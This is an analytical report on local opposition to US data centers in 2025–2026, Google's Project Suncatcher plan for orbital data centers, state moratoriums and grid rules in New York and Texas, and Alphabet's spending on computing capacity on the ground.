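In theory, money might work better. The National Security Institute asked people who did not support a local data center what one-time tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, but 22% would require more than $1 million. Paying $10,000 to every resident of a median-sized county would cost about $240 million. Heatmap's report on a November poll has a more pessimistic headline, *Data Center Developers Can’t Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026).

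The best test of the polls is how people act on real projects. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) reports that supporters of restrictions won 46 of 47 local ballot measures on data centers in November 2026, with about 73% of all votes. They averaged 79% in the six votes on specific projects, so opposition persisted when the data center was real. But most of these votes took place where data centers were already in dispute, so they can't show how a typical community would vote.

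Polls are much worse at predicting how many data centers developers will build. Clark and Halsey found that opposition differed little among California, New York, Texas and Florida. Of the four, Florida seemed the most favorable to large data centers, yet local resistance had put its only two big proposals on hold by February 2026. Texas had no cancellations then, even though opponents there outnumbered supporters. They argue that the largest companies can avoid much of the opposition by expanding campuses they already own, and that getting a grid connection is a bigger problem for these companies. Public opposition threatens smaller developers more because they more often need a new site and a local vote.

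## Google's plan for orbit and the reasons given for it, November 2025 to May 2026

Google announced Project Suncatcher on November 4, 2025, six weeks after it withdrew its rezoning request in Indianapolis. Travis Beals, who runs the Google research team behind the project, had spent two years trying to dismiss a colleague's proposal for solar-powered data centers in space, according to KrASIA's *The AI space race*. Albergotti (2025), in *Google wants to build solar-powered data centers — in space*, quotes him as saying that the team had spent "the past year or so" looking for reasons the idea might fail. The two accounts differ slightly, but they suggest that the work began in 2023 or 2024.

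Smith (2025), in *Google’s “Suncatcher” announced*, writes that his design group made interactive visualizations for the researchers' pitch to Google executives, including chief executive Sundar Pichai and co-founder Sergey Brin. He says the visualizations helped win approval for the project.

### The design of Project Suncatcher

*Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) illustrates Google's design with 81 satellites in a cluster 2 km across, about 650 km above Earth. Neighboring satellites would be roughly 100 to 200 meters apart. The paper presents this cluster only as an example and doesn't fix the size of each satellite, although heise's *Google is also apparently interested in SpaceX data centers in space* describes it as the first planned constellation.

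One of SpaceX's current Starlink satellites has solar panels that produce about 28 kW, by the paper's estimate. If Google's satellites were similar, the whole cluster would have:

81 × 28 kW ≈ 2.3 MW

That is less than a tenth of the average US data center in 2020. A gigawatt would take about 36,000 such satellites.

The laser links require this close spacing. Commercial links between satellites carry 1 to 100 gigabits per second, and Google's design needs about 10,000. Ordinary data center equipment could reach that speed, but it needs far more light at the receiving end, and the light that arrives falls with the square of the distance.

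The paper's figures imply that the satellites would have to be less than 5,000 km apart. At that distance, a receiver gets at most 1.6 microwatts of light, and Google's equipment needs about 240 microwatts.

240 ÷ 1.6 = 150 times as much light

5,000 km ÷ √150 ≈ 410 km

Google puts the practical limit at about 300 km. Flying the satellites much closer together brings a further gain, because the beams stay narrow enough for several to run side by side between the same two satellites. At 320 meters, 16 beams could fit through an opening 10 cm wide. In the laboratory, Google's engineers used one pair of transceivers to send 800 gigabits per second each way across a short gap, a rate still well below the target.

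Such a tight cluster is hard to control. Each satellite follows its own orbit, so the cluster changes shape twice on every trip around Earth. Earth's bulge at the equator would also gradually pull the satellites out of place. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues calculate that a small change to the cluster's proportions would remove most of this drift, so the satellites would need only modest thrust to hold formation. These results come from computer models, and no existing constellation flies nearly as close together.

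The team also tested whether Google's chips could survive radiation. It put a Trillium TPU (one of Google's AI chips) and its host server in a proton beam at a laboratory at the University of California, Davis. A shielded chip in this orbit would receive about 750 rad, a unit of radiation dose, over a five-year mission. The chip's memory began to show irregularities at 2,000 rad. Google gave a single chip as much as 15,000 rad without causing a permanent failure.

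Radiation can also flip a bit in a chip's data without warning, causing the chip to produce a wrong result. This happened about once for every 17 rad in the tests, and a chip in orbit would receive about 150 rad a year.

150 ÷ 17 ≈ 9 silent errors per chip per year

For a chip that answers one request per second, that is about one error in every 3 million answers, which the paper describes as probably acceptable. Training could be harder, because many chips work on the same model and an error on one can affect the rest. A group of 1,000 chips would have about one silent error an hour. The paper leaves the effect on training to later research, along with cooling, repairs and fast links to the ground.

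As its next step, Google planned to launch two prototype satellites by early 2027 with Planet Labs, a satellite imaging company. Albergotti reports that each would carry four TPUs. The mission would test the chips in orbit and the laser link between the satellites.

### Google's stated reasons

Google published the paper and two announcements on the same day, and all three give sunlight as the main reason to put data centers in orbit. A solar panel in the right orbit can collect up to eight times as much energy in a year as one at mid-latitudes on the ground. The paper assumes that AI will keep needing more energy and notes that the Sun emits over 100 trillion times as much power as humanity's total electricity production. This last figure has little practical meaning for satellites near Earth, since almost all of the Sun's light goes elsewhere.

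The paper mentions land and water once, as an "additional benefit" of moving computing off Earth. Beals (2025), in *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design*, writes that the approach "minimizes impact on terrestrial resources" but doesn't name the resources. Google's shorter announcement, *Meet Project Suncatcher, a research moonshot to scale machine learning compute* (2025), mentions only the power of the Sun. None of the three documents gives the electrical grid or local opposition as a reason.

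Pichai also talked about sunlight in a Fox News interview at the end of November, saying that Google wanted to "better harness the energy from the sun" (Rogelberg, 2025, *Google CEO Sundar Pichai says we're just a decade away*). He expected building data centers in space to become more normal in "a decade or so."

Google's silence about local opposition is weak evidence that opposition played no part in its plans. The company was still asking local governments to approve data centers, and saying that it was looking to space because residents objected would not have helped its case.

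### The talks reported in May 2026

The Wall Street Journal's report of May 12 relied on people familiar with the talks. Neither Google nor SpaceX immediately responded to Reuters' request for comment that day. Google then confirmed the talks in an email to The Epoch Times. *Google in Talks With SpaceX, Others About Future Launches for Project Suncatcher* (McLaughlin, 2026) quotes a spokesperson's statement that the company had been "in discussions with SpaceX and others regarding future Suncatcher launches." The quoted statement does not include a price, date or reason.

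It does make clear that Google wanted rockets for its own satellites. Some other accounts are less clear on this point. heise's headline describes Google as interested in SpaceX's data centers, and Brookings says the talks were about developing orbital data centers with SpaceX.

Google also had money in SpaceX. It owned 6.1% of the company, and a Google executive, Don Harrison, sat on SpaceX's board, according to To Vima. Google had invested $900 million in 2015, heise reports. SpaceX's merger with Musk's AI company, xAI, had valued the combined business at $1.25 trillion, which gives a rough value for the stake:

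6.1% × $1.25 trillion ≈ $76 billion

SpaceX was about to go public, and orbital computing was central to its pitch to investors. Bisnow reports that Musk had privately described the share sale as a way to pay for computing in space. A contract with Google would have shown investors that another large company took the idea seriously. The share price SpaceX set in June valued the company at just under $1.8 trillion. At that price, Google's stake would have been worth up to about $110 billion, or somewhat less if the new shares diluted it.

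### Who linked the plan to pressures on the ground

The Journal connected orbital computing with land and power, but it attributed the connection to "many industry leaders" and not to Google. Its report doesn't mention local opposition. McLaughlin wrote that AI developers had become interested in space as they ran into obstacles on the ground, and described the growing demand on power grids. This was her own explanation, and Google's email contains nothing like it. When Google announced Suncatcher, Albergotti had gone further, making his own claim that Earth didn't have enough energy for all the data centers companies wanted.

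The argument about local backlash came mostly from people promoting orbital data centers, or from reporters and investors describing their arguments. TechCrunch attributed it to advocates. KrASIA quotes Jacob Flores, head of research at the investment firm Type One Ventures, who described "less political backlash" as an argument entrepreneurs were making. Scientific American reports that some technology executives described servers in space as a way to escape permitting fights.

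Philip Johnston, who runs the startup Starcloud, made a similar argument in Sequoia Capital's *Greetings, Earthlings*, where he gave limits on new energy projects as the main reason to go to space. He said permits alone could take five to ten years for a new 100 MW power project, particularly in North America. Starcloud had published a white paper on the idea in 2024 and put an AI chip in orbit in November 2025. Johnston's explanation is therefore good evidence of why Starcloud chose orbit, but the company sells computing in space and has no large business on the ground to protect.

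Other coverage explained Google's talks without mentioning residents. Bisnow cited uninterrupted solar power. Tom's Hardware's *Google reportedly in talks with SpaceX to launch its orbital data centers* also mentioned solar power and said the news could boost SpaceX's share sale. Heise put the talks mainly in the context of the sale and Google's stake.

The Cool Down, an environmental news site, linked the talks to Gallup's poll. The two stories were easy to combine because Gallup published its results on May 13, a day after the Journal's report. Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* (2026) reported the results by May 14. But the poll asked only about data centers in people's own areas, and the two stories appearing in the same week is not evidence that one caused the other.

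### Whether those pressures caused the plan

Reuters' *Google says US transmission system is biggest challenge for connecting data centers* (2026) reports that Marsden Hanna, Google's head of sustainability and climate policy, said in January 2026 that connecting to the transmission system had become the biggest problem in powering the company's data centers from the grid. He said the wait was more than a decade in some places. Techzine's *Connecting data centers to the power grid poses a major obstacle* quotes his example of a utility that said it would need 12 years just to study a connection.

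Pichai expressed similar worries in February 2026. When an analyst asked Google's leaders what worried them, Pichai named computing capacity and "all the constraints, be it power, land, supply chain constraints," according to Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*. He didn't mention orbit in that answer. Google had also lost the site in Indianapolis and faced a delay in Hermantown, Minnesota.

These problems make it plausible that Google would look for alternatives. A utility that needs 12 years for a study would finish in 2038, and Google's researchers think orbit could become affordable by the mid-2030s. Where grid waits are longest, then, orbit might be no slower. But building in another state with a shorter wait would be much easier.

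The dates are a problem for anyone who thinks the two widely quoted figures prompted the plan:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2023 or 2024 | Google's researchers begin to study the idea |
| September 22, 2025 | Google withdraws its request in Indianapolis |
| November 4, 2025 | Google announces Project Suncatcher |
| February 24, 2026 | Sightline forecasts that 30 to 50% of the year's capacity will be late |
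| March 2–18, 2026 | Gallup conducts its survey |
| April 1, 2026 | Bloomberg applies Sightline's data to the United States |
| May 12, 2026 | The Journal reports Google's talks with SpaceX |
| May 13, 2026 | Gallup publishes its results |

Both figures came out more than three months after Google's announcement, so neither can have led Google to start the project.

Local opposition and grid limits could still have helped prompt the project, because residents were fighting data centers and utilities were running short of capacity well before anyone measured the effects. But in 2023 and 2024 the local fights were still mostly scattered. Google's loss in Indianapolis came too late to have started the project, since the company could not have done the radiation tests, laser experiments and orbital modeling in the six weeks between that loss and the announcement.

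Google's timetable also doesn't fit an attempt to replace blocked sites. If a city rejects a data center in 2026, the company will lack that capacity around 2028 or 2029, but Pichai was talking about the mid-2030s. Robbie Schingler, a co-founder of Planet Labs, told KrASIA that competitive data centers in space were "literally 10 years away." Agüera y Arcas and colleagues instead argue for starting early because the technology will take years to scale up and launch prices should fall in the meantime.

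The planned prototypes were also small. Together they would carry eight TPUs, while Alphabet expected $175 billion to $185 billion of capital spending in 2026, mostly on computers and data centers on the ground. Moving data centers to orbit would not relieve every shortage, because satellites need the same chips and memory. Lichtenberg reports that data centers were on course to use nearly half of the world's memory supply.

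The causal claim is most convincing for energy. The paper begins with the growing power demand of data centers and mentions Google's investments in new kinds of power generation, including nuclear, fusion and geothermal energy. Suncatcher looks like another long-term bet of this kind. The paper also compares the cost of launching satellites with what US data centers pay for power, so expensive electricity on the ground makes orbit more attractive. Conversely, Albergotti points out that plentiful power on Earth in ten years could make the whole idea impractical. A long-term worry about energy therefore probably helped motivate the project, though that worry is much broader than the grid delays and zoning fights of 2026.

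Research interest is at least as well documented. Beals describes a scientist who couldn't find a reason to reject an unusual idea, and Google compares the project with its early work on self-driving cars and quantum computers. Google has started many such projects that never became businesses, so it doesn't need an urgent problem to start another.

Google's stake in SpaceX is a weaker explanation for the talks. Google named Planet Labs as its partner when it announced Suncatcher, and in May it was also talking to other launch companies. The stake gave Google a reason to want SpaceX's share sale to go well, but there is no evidence that Google started the talks for that purpose. A shortage of rockets is a simpler explanation for their timing. Baiju Bhatt, founder of the startup Cowboy Space, told TechCrunch that launches would still be "very, very scarce" in three or four years, Bisnow reports.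 Flores expected SpaceX to give priority to its own computing satellites. Any company that wanted to launch many satellites later in the decade therefore had good reason to negotiate early.

Comparisons with China and OpenAI also suggest that pressures on the ground are neither necessary nor sufficient to create interest in orbital data centers. China has far less trouble powering its data centers, which account for about 0.8% of its grid compared with 6% in the United States, according to figures in KrASIA. Yet Chinese organizations launched 12 computing satellites in 2025, and the government set up a committee on space computing in April 2026. The comparison is imperfect because China is more interested in processing data collected in space, the investor Hong Shangguan told KrASIA. OpenAI depends on some of the American sites with the worst delays, but in February 2026 its chief executive,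 Sam Altman, called data centers in space ridiculous, heise reports.

Google's internal records, especially the proposal that Pichai and Brin saw, could largely settle whether local opposition and grid limits pushed the company toward orbit. If the proposal compared orbit with particular sites that Google couldn't connect to the grid or get approved, that would be strong evidence that they did. If the project's budget rose soon after Google lost a site or a utility quoted it a long wait for power, that would suggest that such setbacks sped up the work, even if they didn't start it.

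Outsiders could more easily check the terms of a launch contract. A contract to launch thousands of satellites before 2030 would mean Google was counting on orbit for capacity it couldn't build on the ground, while a few launches spread over several years would fit a research project.

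## Moratoriums, elections and power rules, May to December 2026

When the Journal reported Google's talks with SpaceX, no state had stopped approving large data centers. New York became the first to do so in July, and Texas halted new grid connections for them in August. In November, voters in ten states approved nearly all the local restrictions on their ballots.

Project counts lag behind these events. In early September, the newest report on Data Center Watch's site covered January to March, when Data Center Watch found active opposition groups in 49 states. McLaren's third-quarter total is about half of Data Center Watch's first-quarter total, but that may not be a real drop, because McLaren was describing cancellations, while Data Center Watch also counts delays.

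The table lists the main bans and pauses that took shape after mid-May.

| Date in 2026 | Place | What it stops | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2 | Monterey Park, California | All data centers | Ban |
| July 14 | New York State | State environmental permits for data centers of 50 MW or more | Until the state finishes an impact study |
| August 3 | Texas | Approval of new data center connections to the state's main grid | Until ERCOT finishes an audit |
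| September | Loudoun County, Virginia | New data center applications | Pause |
| September 21 | Texas | State environmental permits for data centers | Until ERCOT and the state water board finish their audits |
| November 3 | Nine communities in Ohio | All data centers in five, those above 25 MW in four | Ban |

Monterey Park voters passed the ban by 86% to 14%, and construction was almost ready to start on at least one data center there, according to CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results*.

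### New York's pause on state permits

Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, signed Executive Order No. 62 on July 14. It pauses discretionary permits from the state's Department of Environmental Conservation for data centers that can use 50 MW or more. Data centers used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care are exempt.

The order pauses permits from the department, which is narrower than the moratorium on construction that news reports often described. Towns and counties can still issue their own permits, as DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) explains. The pause also spares applications the department had declared complete before the order. It makes no exception for projects already under construction, so a developer that had started work but still needed a state permit could be unable to continue. Local approval alone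 is unlikely to be enough for a large campus, which would normally need a state air permit for its backup generators.

The pause ends when the Department of Public Service completes a statewide study of how data centers affect the grid, water, air and nearby communities. Foley's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) points out that the order has no fixed deadline, and that one year is how long Hochul says the process will take. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026) instead gives one year as the limit. The department has to hold a public hearing and take comments before it finishes the study, so the process could easily take longer than a year.

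The order mentions nearly 12 GW of data center requests in the state grid operator's queue as of May 2026, more than 8 GW of which arrived in 2025 alone. The pause probably affects much less than 12 GW in practice. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026) puts the development it halted at $10 billion. For a rough conversion, the 600 MW complex that residents fought in Oldham County, Kentucky, was a $6 billion project, according to Data Center Watch:

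$6 billion ÷ 0.6 GW = $10 billion per GW

At that price, New York's order delayed about 1 GW. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the cost of a data center varies widely, especially with whether the chips are included. Still, it suggests that most of the 12 GW was far from ready for a permit.

A broader bill, A11560, passed the Assembly on June 4 but had not become law by late July. It would apply some rules to data centers as small as 1 MW. Data centers of 20 MW or more would have to fund programs for their host communities. Unlike the order, the bill would exempt projects that had already begun construction.

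### The Texas audit

The Texas order matters more because Texas has far more planned capacity. It was also a sharp reversal. In November 2025, Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, said he wanted the state to become an "epicenter of AI development" (Cobler, 2026, *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*). That month he also appeared with Sundar Pichai at Google's data center in Midlothian, Texas.

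On August 3, 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott told ERCOT and the state's utility commission to audit every data center seeking a grid connection before approving any more. He put all pending requests at about 474 GW in his letter, 90% of it for data centers, according to Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026). ERCOT must refuse to connect any project that breaks existing rules or doesn't cooperate.

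The audit requires developers to disclose their tax breaks, owners, expected water and power use, and plans for managing noise, lights and traffic. Abbott had some reason to make the answers compulsory. Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December* reports that only 28 companies replied when state agencies surveyed operators about water and power in April.

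ERCOT is starting with about 300 projects in "Batch Zero," the first group it will study together under its new process. It planned to check leases or purchase agreements and orders for equipment with long delivery times, and to visit sites due to receive power soon. ERCOT expected the group to move forward in mid-December and hoped to file its reports by December 10. It also planned to question developers of projects between 25 and 75 MW, which are too small for Batch Zero but total about 8.8 GW.

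It is uncertain how much the Texas audit will harm developers. BloombergNEF estimates that it could delay 49.8 GW of data centers and cost developers up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*).

49.8 GW ÷ 474 GW ≈ 11% of the queue

$15 billion ÷ 49.8 GW ≈ $300 million per GW

Even 11% of this queue is more than the 31 GW that all US data centers drew in 2025. But ERCOT had always planned to verify the Batch Zero projects, and the main change was that it had to do so earlier. In its August filing, it did not ask to move the April 9, 2027 deadline for the study results, though it warned that it might have to. It also asked to let its most advanced projects continue through a separate grid stability test, six of them in the August round and up to 17 in the November round. If ERCOT meets the April deadline, many developers will have lost much less time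 than the full length of the pause.

Lawyers and reporters disagree about whether to call this a moratorium. Gibson Dunn wrote in mid-August that it was not one. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) likewise reported that the order left out many projects. A data center that generates all its own power, for example, has no grid connection for ERCOT to delay.

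Abbott's second order largely closed that gap. On September 21 he told the state's environmental agency to issue no more permits to data centers until ERCOT and the Texas Water Development Board had finished their audits. An on-site gas plant needs an air permit, so a developer could no longer avoid the pause just by going off the grid. The pause can now fairly be called a moratorium, though it is temporary and doesn't stop work for which a developer already has permits.

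The timing also suggests an electoral motive. Abbott was running for reelection, and ERCOT said it would not approve any large data centers to come online until after the vote. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, accused him of acting late and of taking millions of dollars from data center executives. *Data center audit lacks specifics* (Cobler, 2026) reports that policy watchers doubted the audits would slow the industry much.

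### Where pauses could spread

By early September, at least 15 states had moratorium bills in progress, but few of the bills had much chance of passing soon, according to Heatmap News' *These 5 States Are Primed for a Data Center Pause* (2026). Heatmap considered New Hampshire the most likely to act. Governor Kelly Ayotte, a Republican, said in August that it made no sense to put a data center in her state, and she planned to include a moratorium in her 2027 budget proposal. The immediate cause was a possible hyperscale project at a closed coal plant in Bow. In Arizona, Attorney General Kris Mayes, a Democrat, called for a statewide pause because of the strain on water and the grid.

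New Hampshire has almost no data centers, so a freeze there would have little effect on the industry. In June, Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis made the same point about Maine and four counties in Indiana. Their argument weakened over the summer. DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit* covers a pause in a state central to the industry's plans, and DCD also reported in September that Loudoun County, Virginia, had voted to pause new applications. Loudoun did so even though data center revenue has helped it cut property taxes, so tax revenue may be a less reliable argument for developers than it was in Indianapolis.

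### The November elections

More communities turned to ballot measures after Maine's governor vetoed a statewide moratorium in April, according to MultiState, a firm that follows state legislation. A ballot measure lets residents restrict data centers even if their elected officials want them. It also means opponents don't have to organize again for each new project, as they usually do in zoning fights.

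On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures involving data centers. Trapnell (2026) reports in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* that they chose the more restrictive option in all but one. Lundry's slightly larger count also includes only one defeat.

Ohio had 21 of the 41. Voters approved outright bans in Granville, Hubbard, Piqua, Upper Sandusky and Urbana, which already had a moratorium. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centers that use more than 25 MW. The average US data center that opened in 2025 was more than three times that size. MultiState had reported that Ohio might hold a statewide vote on a ban above 25 MW, but the Ohio results Trapnell describes were all local.

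The measures elsewhere were less uniform:

- In Illinois, all seven went against data centers, but some only asked for voters' advice.
- A community in New Jersey also voted against data centers in an advisory question.
- One community in California and one in Florida approved bans.
- Voters in Nevada refused to allow data centers in an area called the Eldorado Valley Transfer Area.
- A Wisconsin measure will require voters' approval for any development that costs more than $450 million.

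The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a measure to require extra reviews for industrial projects, including data centers. The vote is weak evidence of support for data centers because the measure covered other industries too.

These votes directly affect only a small part of the country, and a developer turned away from Piqua can look for land in another town. They matter more as a warning to officials who have yet to vote on a project. Officials in 2027 will have dozens of election results to show them how voters feel, whereas the Indianapolis council in 2025 had to judge from petitions and crowded meetings.

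Data centers were also an election issue. In Ohio, Democrat Sherrod Brown made them central to his Senate campaign and called the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers." Brown won, but voters were weighing many other issues too, so the result does not show that data centers decided the race. In Texas, the Republican Senate candidate, Attorney General Ken Paxton, proposed banning AI data centers in rural areas and ending their state tax breaks. Aaron Games, a rancher and lifelong Republican voter, told state legislators that he was about to vote for a Democrat because of a power line planned across his family's land.

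### Divisions within both parties

Levy (2026) reports in *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand* that growing opposition led President Donald Trump to defend the data center industry, and calls him perhaps its biggest booster.

Three other Republicans, Abbott, Ayotte and Paxton, proposed or imposed limits in the months before the election, even though their party's leader supported rapid construction. Democrats were also divided. Hochul imposed a moratorium, while Maine's governor, Janet Mills, had vetoed one.

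A company therefore can't avoid the dispute by choosing states that one party controls. Officials of either party who answer to people living near the sites have tended to become more restrictive. It has also become harder to treat a refusal as a "routing problem," as Lichtenberg did in May, because a pause on state permits covers every town in the state.

### How developers responded

By August 10, a growing group of developers in Texas, including Skybox Datacenters and the bitcoin miner Mara, had committed to Abbott's standards (Patel, 2026, *More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards*). Power companies also endorsed ERCOT's plan to study projects in batches. Abbott's office presented the commitments as proof that his order was working.

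Six weeks after the developers made these commitments, Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits. If they had hoped to persuade him to relax it, they had not succeeded by late September. Cooperation may still help individual companies, because ERCOT will remove from Batch Zero any that fail to respond.

Other companies went to court. TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* describes AI firms that sue over local opposition as "already finding victory." But two legal efforts in September went badly. In Archbald, Pennsylvania, Cornell Realty Management asked every local official with a vote on its project to step aside because their earlier statements against development could show bias, and wanted an independent examiner to run the hearings instead. The officials refused, according to Heatmap News' *All the Data Center News That’s Fit to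 Print* (2026).

In the second case, the utility Entergy sued the *Arkansas Democrat-Gazette* for reporting on a deal in which Google would make payments for a large solar farm to power a data center. Entergy claimed that the terms were a trade secret and that a state commission had released them by accident. On September 9, federal judge Lee Rudofsky rejected Entergy's request for an order to stop the newspaper from publishing more, but the lawsuit continued. Even a win for Entergy could have hurt Google's standing with its neighbors, given how much secrecy had angered residents in Indianapolis.

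Developers may also have to pay communities more. Hochul's order gave a state agency 60 days to write a guide for towns that negotiate with developers, meant to cover local investment funds, infrastructure, union labor and hiring. The guide could strengthen a small town's position against a large company, but a payment only helps a developer if residents are willing to accept a data center.

### The new power rules for a 1 GW project

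The power rules that followed were mostly meant to make data centers pay for the equipment they need and prove that their projects are real. In June, before the audit, Abbott ordered the Texas regulators to make data centers cover the full cost of the electric infrastructure built to serve them. In July the chair of the utility commission, Thomas Gleeson, replied with a list of what the agencies had already done and asked the legislature for more authority, so some of the policy may have to wait for a new law.

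A developer planning 1 GW in Texas would now have to take these steps:

1. Show that it controls the site.
2. Post the $50 million in security that was only a proposal in March. ERCOT now checks for it as part of the audit.
3. Provide purchase orders or delivery schedules for major equipment.
4. Answer the questions about water, tax breaks, ownership and effects on neighbors.
5. Wait for the results of a batch study. These are due in April 2027 for projects in Batch Zero, while a project that applies now has to join a later group.

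A $50 million payment is a small part of what a hyperscaler spends on a gigawatt campus, but a much bigger obstacle for a landowner hoping to attract a tenant. Jessie Horn, a lawyer for the utility commission, described the payment as an incentive to ask for the right amount of power. Well-funded companies also have to wait for the audit, but the new steps should help them in the long run by removing competitors from the queue.

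The audit also delayed ERCOT's long-term forecast of demand, because ERCOT wanted to include only verified projects. The forecast influences which lines and substations get built, so a late one could slow the grid's expansion. ERCOT argues that the wait will make the forecast more realistic.

New York's power rules are at an earlier stage. Hochul told the Department of Public Service to consider a fund that would protect other customers from the cost of serving data centers. Under the options the department is considering, a new 1 GW campus might have to pay for grid equipment up front, use less power when supplies are short and help pay for new clean energy. It might also have to pay into an insurance pool to cover equipment that no one else would need if the campus closed. A separate working group is to apply the principle that whoever benefits from a grid upgrade pays for it. The developer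 can't yet calculate these costs, and it can't get a new state environmental permit in the meantime.

In the PJM region, the price of generating capacity stayed close to its record. For a data center that needs 1 GW of capacity all year, the newer price of $325 per megawatt per day comes to:

$325 × 1,000 MW × 365 days ≈ $119 million a year

The same capacity would have cost about $11 million at the price for the year starting in June 2024. The slight fall from the record reverses little of that increase and is not evidence that supply has caught up with demand.

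In Texas, ERCOT's queue kept growing through the summer, but it contains so much phantom load that its size is a poor measure of real demand. The audit is a better guide to the pressure on developers, and in early December it was still delaying the first 300 projects. If ERCOT removes many speculative requests and releases the rest on schedule, serious projects could get connected faster in 2027. That would not add any power plants or help developers in places where residents had just voted for a ban.

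## How Google added computing capacity on the ground in 2025 and 2026

Google kept raising its spending on data centers through the months of bans and pauses. Its parent company, Alphabet, had capital spending of $52.5 billion in 2024 and expected $91 billion to $93 billion in 2025, according to Reuters' *Alphabet hikes capex again after earnings beat on strong ad, cloud demand* (2025). Capital spending covers purchases that a company will use for years, which for Alphabet are mostly computers, data centers and the land under them.

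Alphabet originally forecast capital spending of $175 billion to $185 billion for 2026. S&P Global (2026) reported in May that the company had raised the forecast by $5 billion, and in July that it had raised it again, to between $195 billion and $205 billion. Alphabet kept that forecast in October (Gerut, 2026). The middle of the range is nearly four times what the company spent in 2024.

The second-quarter figure below is the half-year total in Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly report to US regulators, minus the first-quarter figure.

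| Quarter of 2026 | Capital spending |
|---|---|
| First | $35.7 billion |
| Second | $44.9 billion |
| Third | $51.4 billion |
| Total so far | $132.0 billion |

To meet its forecast, Alphabet has to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the last three months of the year. Gerut puts spending in 2027 at $300 billion. Alphabet has said only that spending will increase significantly, according to Eastmoney (2026), a Chinese financial news site.

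These totals are worldwide and include some offices. About 60% of the planned spending is for servers, and the rest is for data centers and networking equipment. Zoning boards don't regulate servers, but servers can't run without a building and a power supply. At the end of June, Alphabet had $122.8 billion of property and equipment that was not yet in service, up from $78.6 billion six months earlier. The total shows how much money would sit idle if power arrived late. The increase doesn't prove that sites were late, because any company that builds this fast will have a lot of unfinished work.

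Alphabet's capital spending exceeded the cash its business brought in by $5.9 billion in the second quarter and $9.1 billion in the third. In June the company raised about $49.6 billion by selling new shares, partly to pay for AI computing.

Alphabet also leases data centers that other companies build. By the end of September, it had signed $130.5 billion of data center and energy leases that had not yet begun (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*), up from $85.2 billion three months earlier. The leases in the earlier total start between 2026 and 2031, and the longest lasts 26 years, so at least one will run into the 2050s. Google is therefore committed to buildings on the ground well past the mid-2030s, when its researchers think orbit could become affordable.

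Google has made a third kind of commitment, called a backstop, which is a promise to pay if someone else can't. A developer that builds a data center for a young AI company may find it hard to borrow, because the tenant could fail. If Google guarantees the rent, lenders take less risk. If the tenant defaults, Google can take over the lease and use the building or sublet it. Alphabet's backstops and guarantees for data centers and power equipment grew from about $51 billion at the end of June to $98.5 billion at the end of September.

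With leases and backstops, another company usually has to find the land and deal with any local opposition. That may appeal to Google after its defeat in Indianapolis, although the need to add capacity quickly is reason enough to lease.

### Buying a power developer

In *Supporting the White House Ratepayer Protection Pledge*, Google's head of data center energy called energy "the biggest constraint to growth" for the country (Corio, 2026). Google's largest single purchase to deal with that constraint was Intersect, which develops power plants and places data centers and other heavy electricity users beside them. Alphabet announced the deal on December 22, 2025, seven weeks after announcing Project Suncatcher, and completed the deal on March 10, 2026.

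Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet Completes $4.75 Billion Acquisition of Intersect Power* (2026) gives the price as $4.75 billion in cash plus Intersect's debt, while Alphabet's filing gives $5.9 billion after adjustments. The filing lists $1.2 billion of debt separately, so the debt doesn't explain the difference. The value of the minority stake Google already owned in Intersect may account for part of it.

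The purchase brought Google a staff of developers and several gigawatts of energy and data center projects, planned or under construction, but little electricity that was already being generated. The deal left out Intersect's operating plants in Texas and all its operating and planned plants in California, according to Orrick's *Intersect to be Acquired by Alphabet for $4.75 Billion* (2025). According to Energy-Storage.news' *Google completes US$4.75 billion Intersect Power acquisition*, Intersect's owners moved its grid-connected power business into a separate company, IPX Power.

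Google and Intersect had been partners since December 2024. Their first combined data center and power plant was under construction in Haskell County, Texas, when Alphabet announced the purchase, TechInformed reports. The companies are building the two together so that new supply comes online with the new demand. If the plant produces enough when the grid is short of power, the utility needs less new generation to serve the data center. Electricity that travels only a few hundred yards also doesn't use capacity on long-distance transmission lines.

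A power plant beside a data center can still have a grid connection for backup power or to export surplus, so the purchase is compatible with Wood Mackenzie's finding that Google preferred grid power to independent plants. Owning a developer doesn't remove the need for permits. Intersect uses gas as well as renewable power, so the Texas pause on environmental permits could delay later projects of this kind, even if the Haskell County project already has the permits it needs.

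Google also buys power from plants it doesn't own. Alphabet's energy contracts last from two to 26 years, with obligations as late as 2054. They generally include "take-or-pay" terms, which require Google to pay for a minimum amount of energy even if it uses less. These terms give the owner of a planned power plant a dependable income to borrow against, but they expose Google to a loss if it can't open a data center in time to use the power.

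Some of Alphabet's guarantees, covering up to $7.6 billion as of the end of June, let its energy suppliers order scarce equipment with long delivery times. A supplier can then reserve a transformer or turbine before it has a final contract to sell the power.

### Using less power when the grid is strained

In 2025 Google signed demand response agreements with the Tennessee Valley Authority and Indiana Michigan Power, under which it reduces its electricity use when supplies are short. Canary Media's *Google’s new plan to keep its data centers from stressing the grid* reports that these were Google's first such agreements to target machine learning, the work of training and running AI models. The US Department of Energy had found no other data center operator in the country that adjusted its power use to grid conditions.

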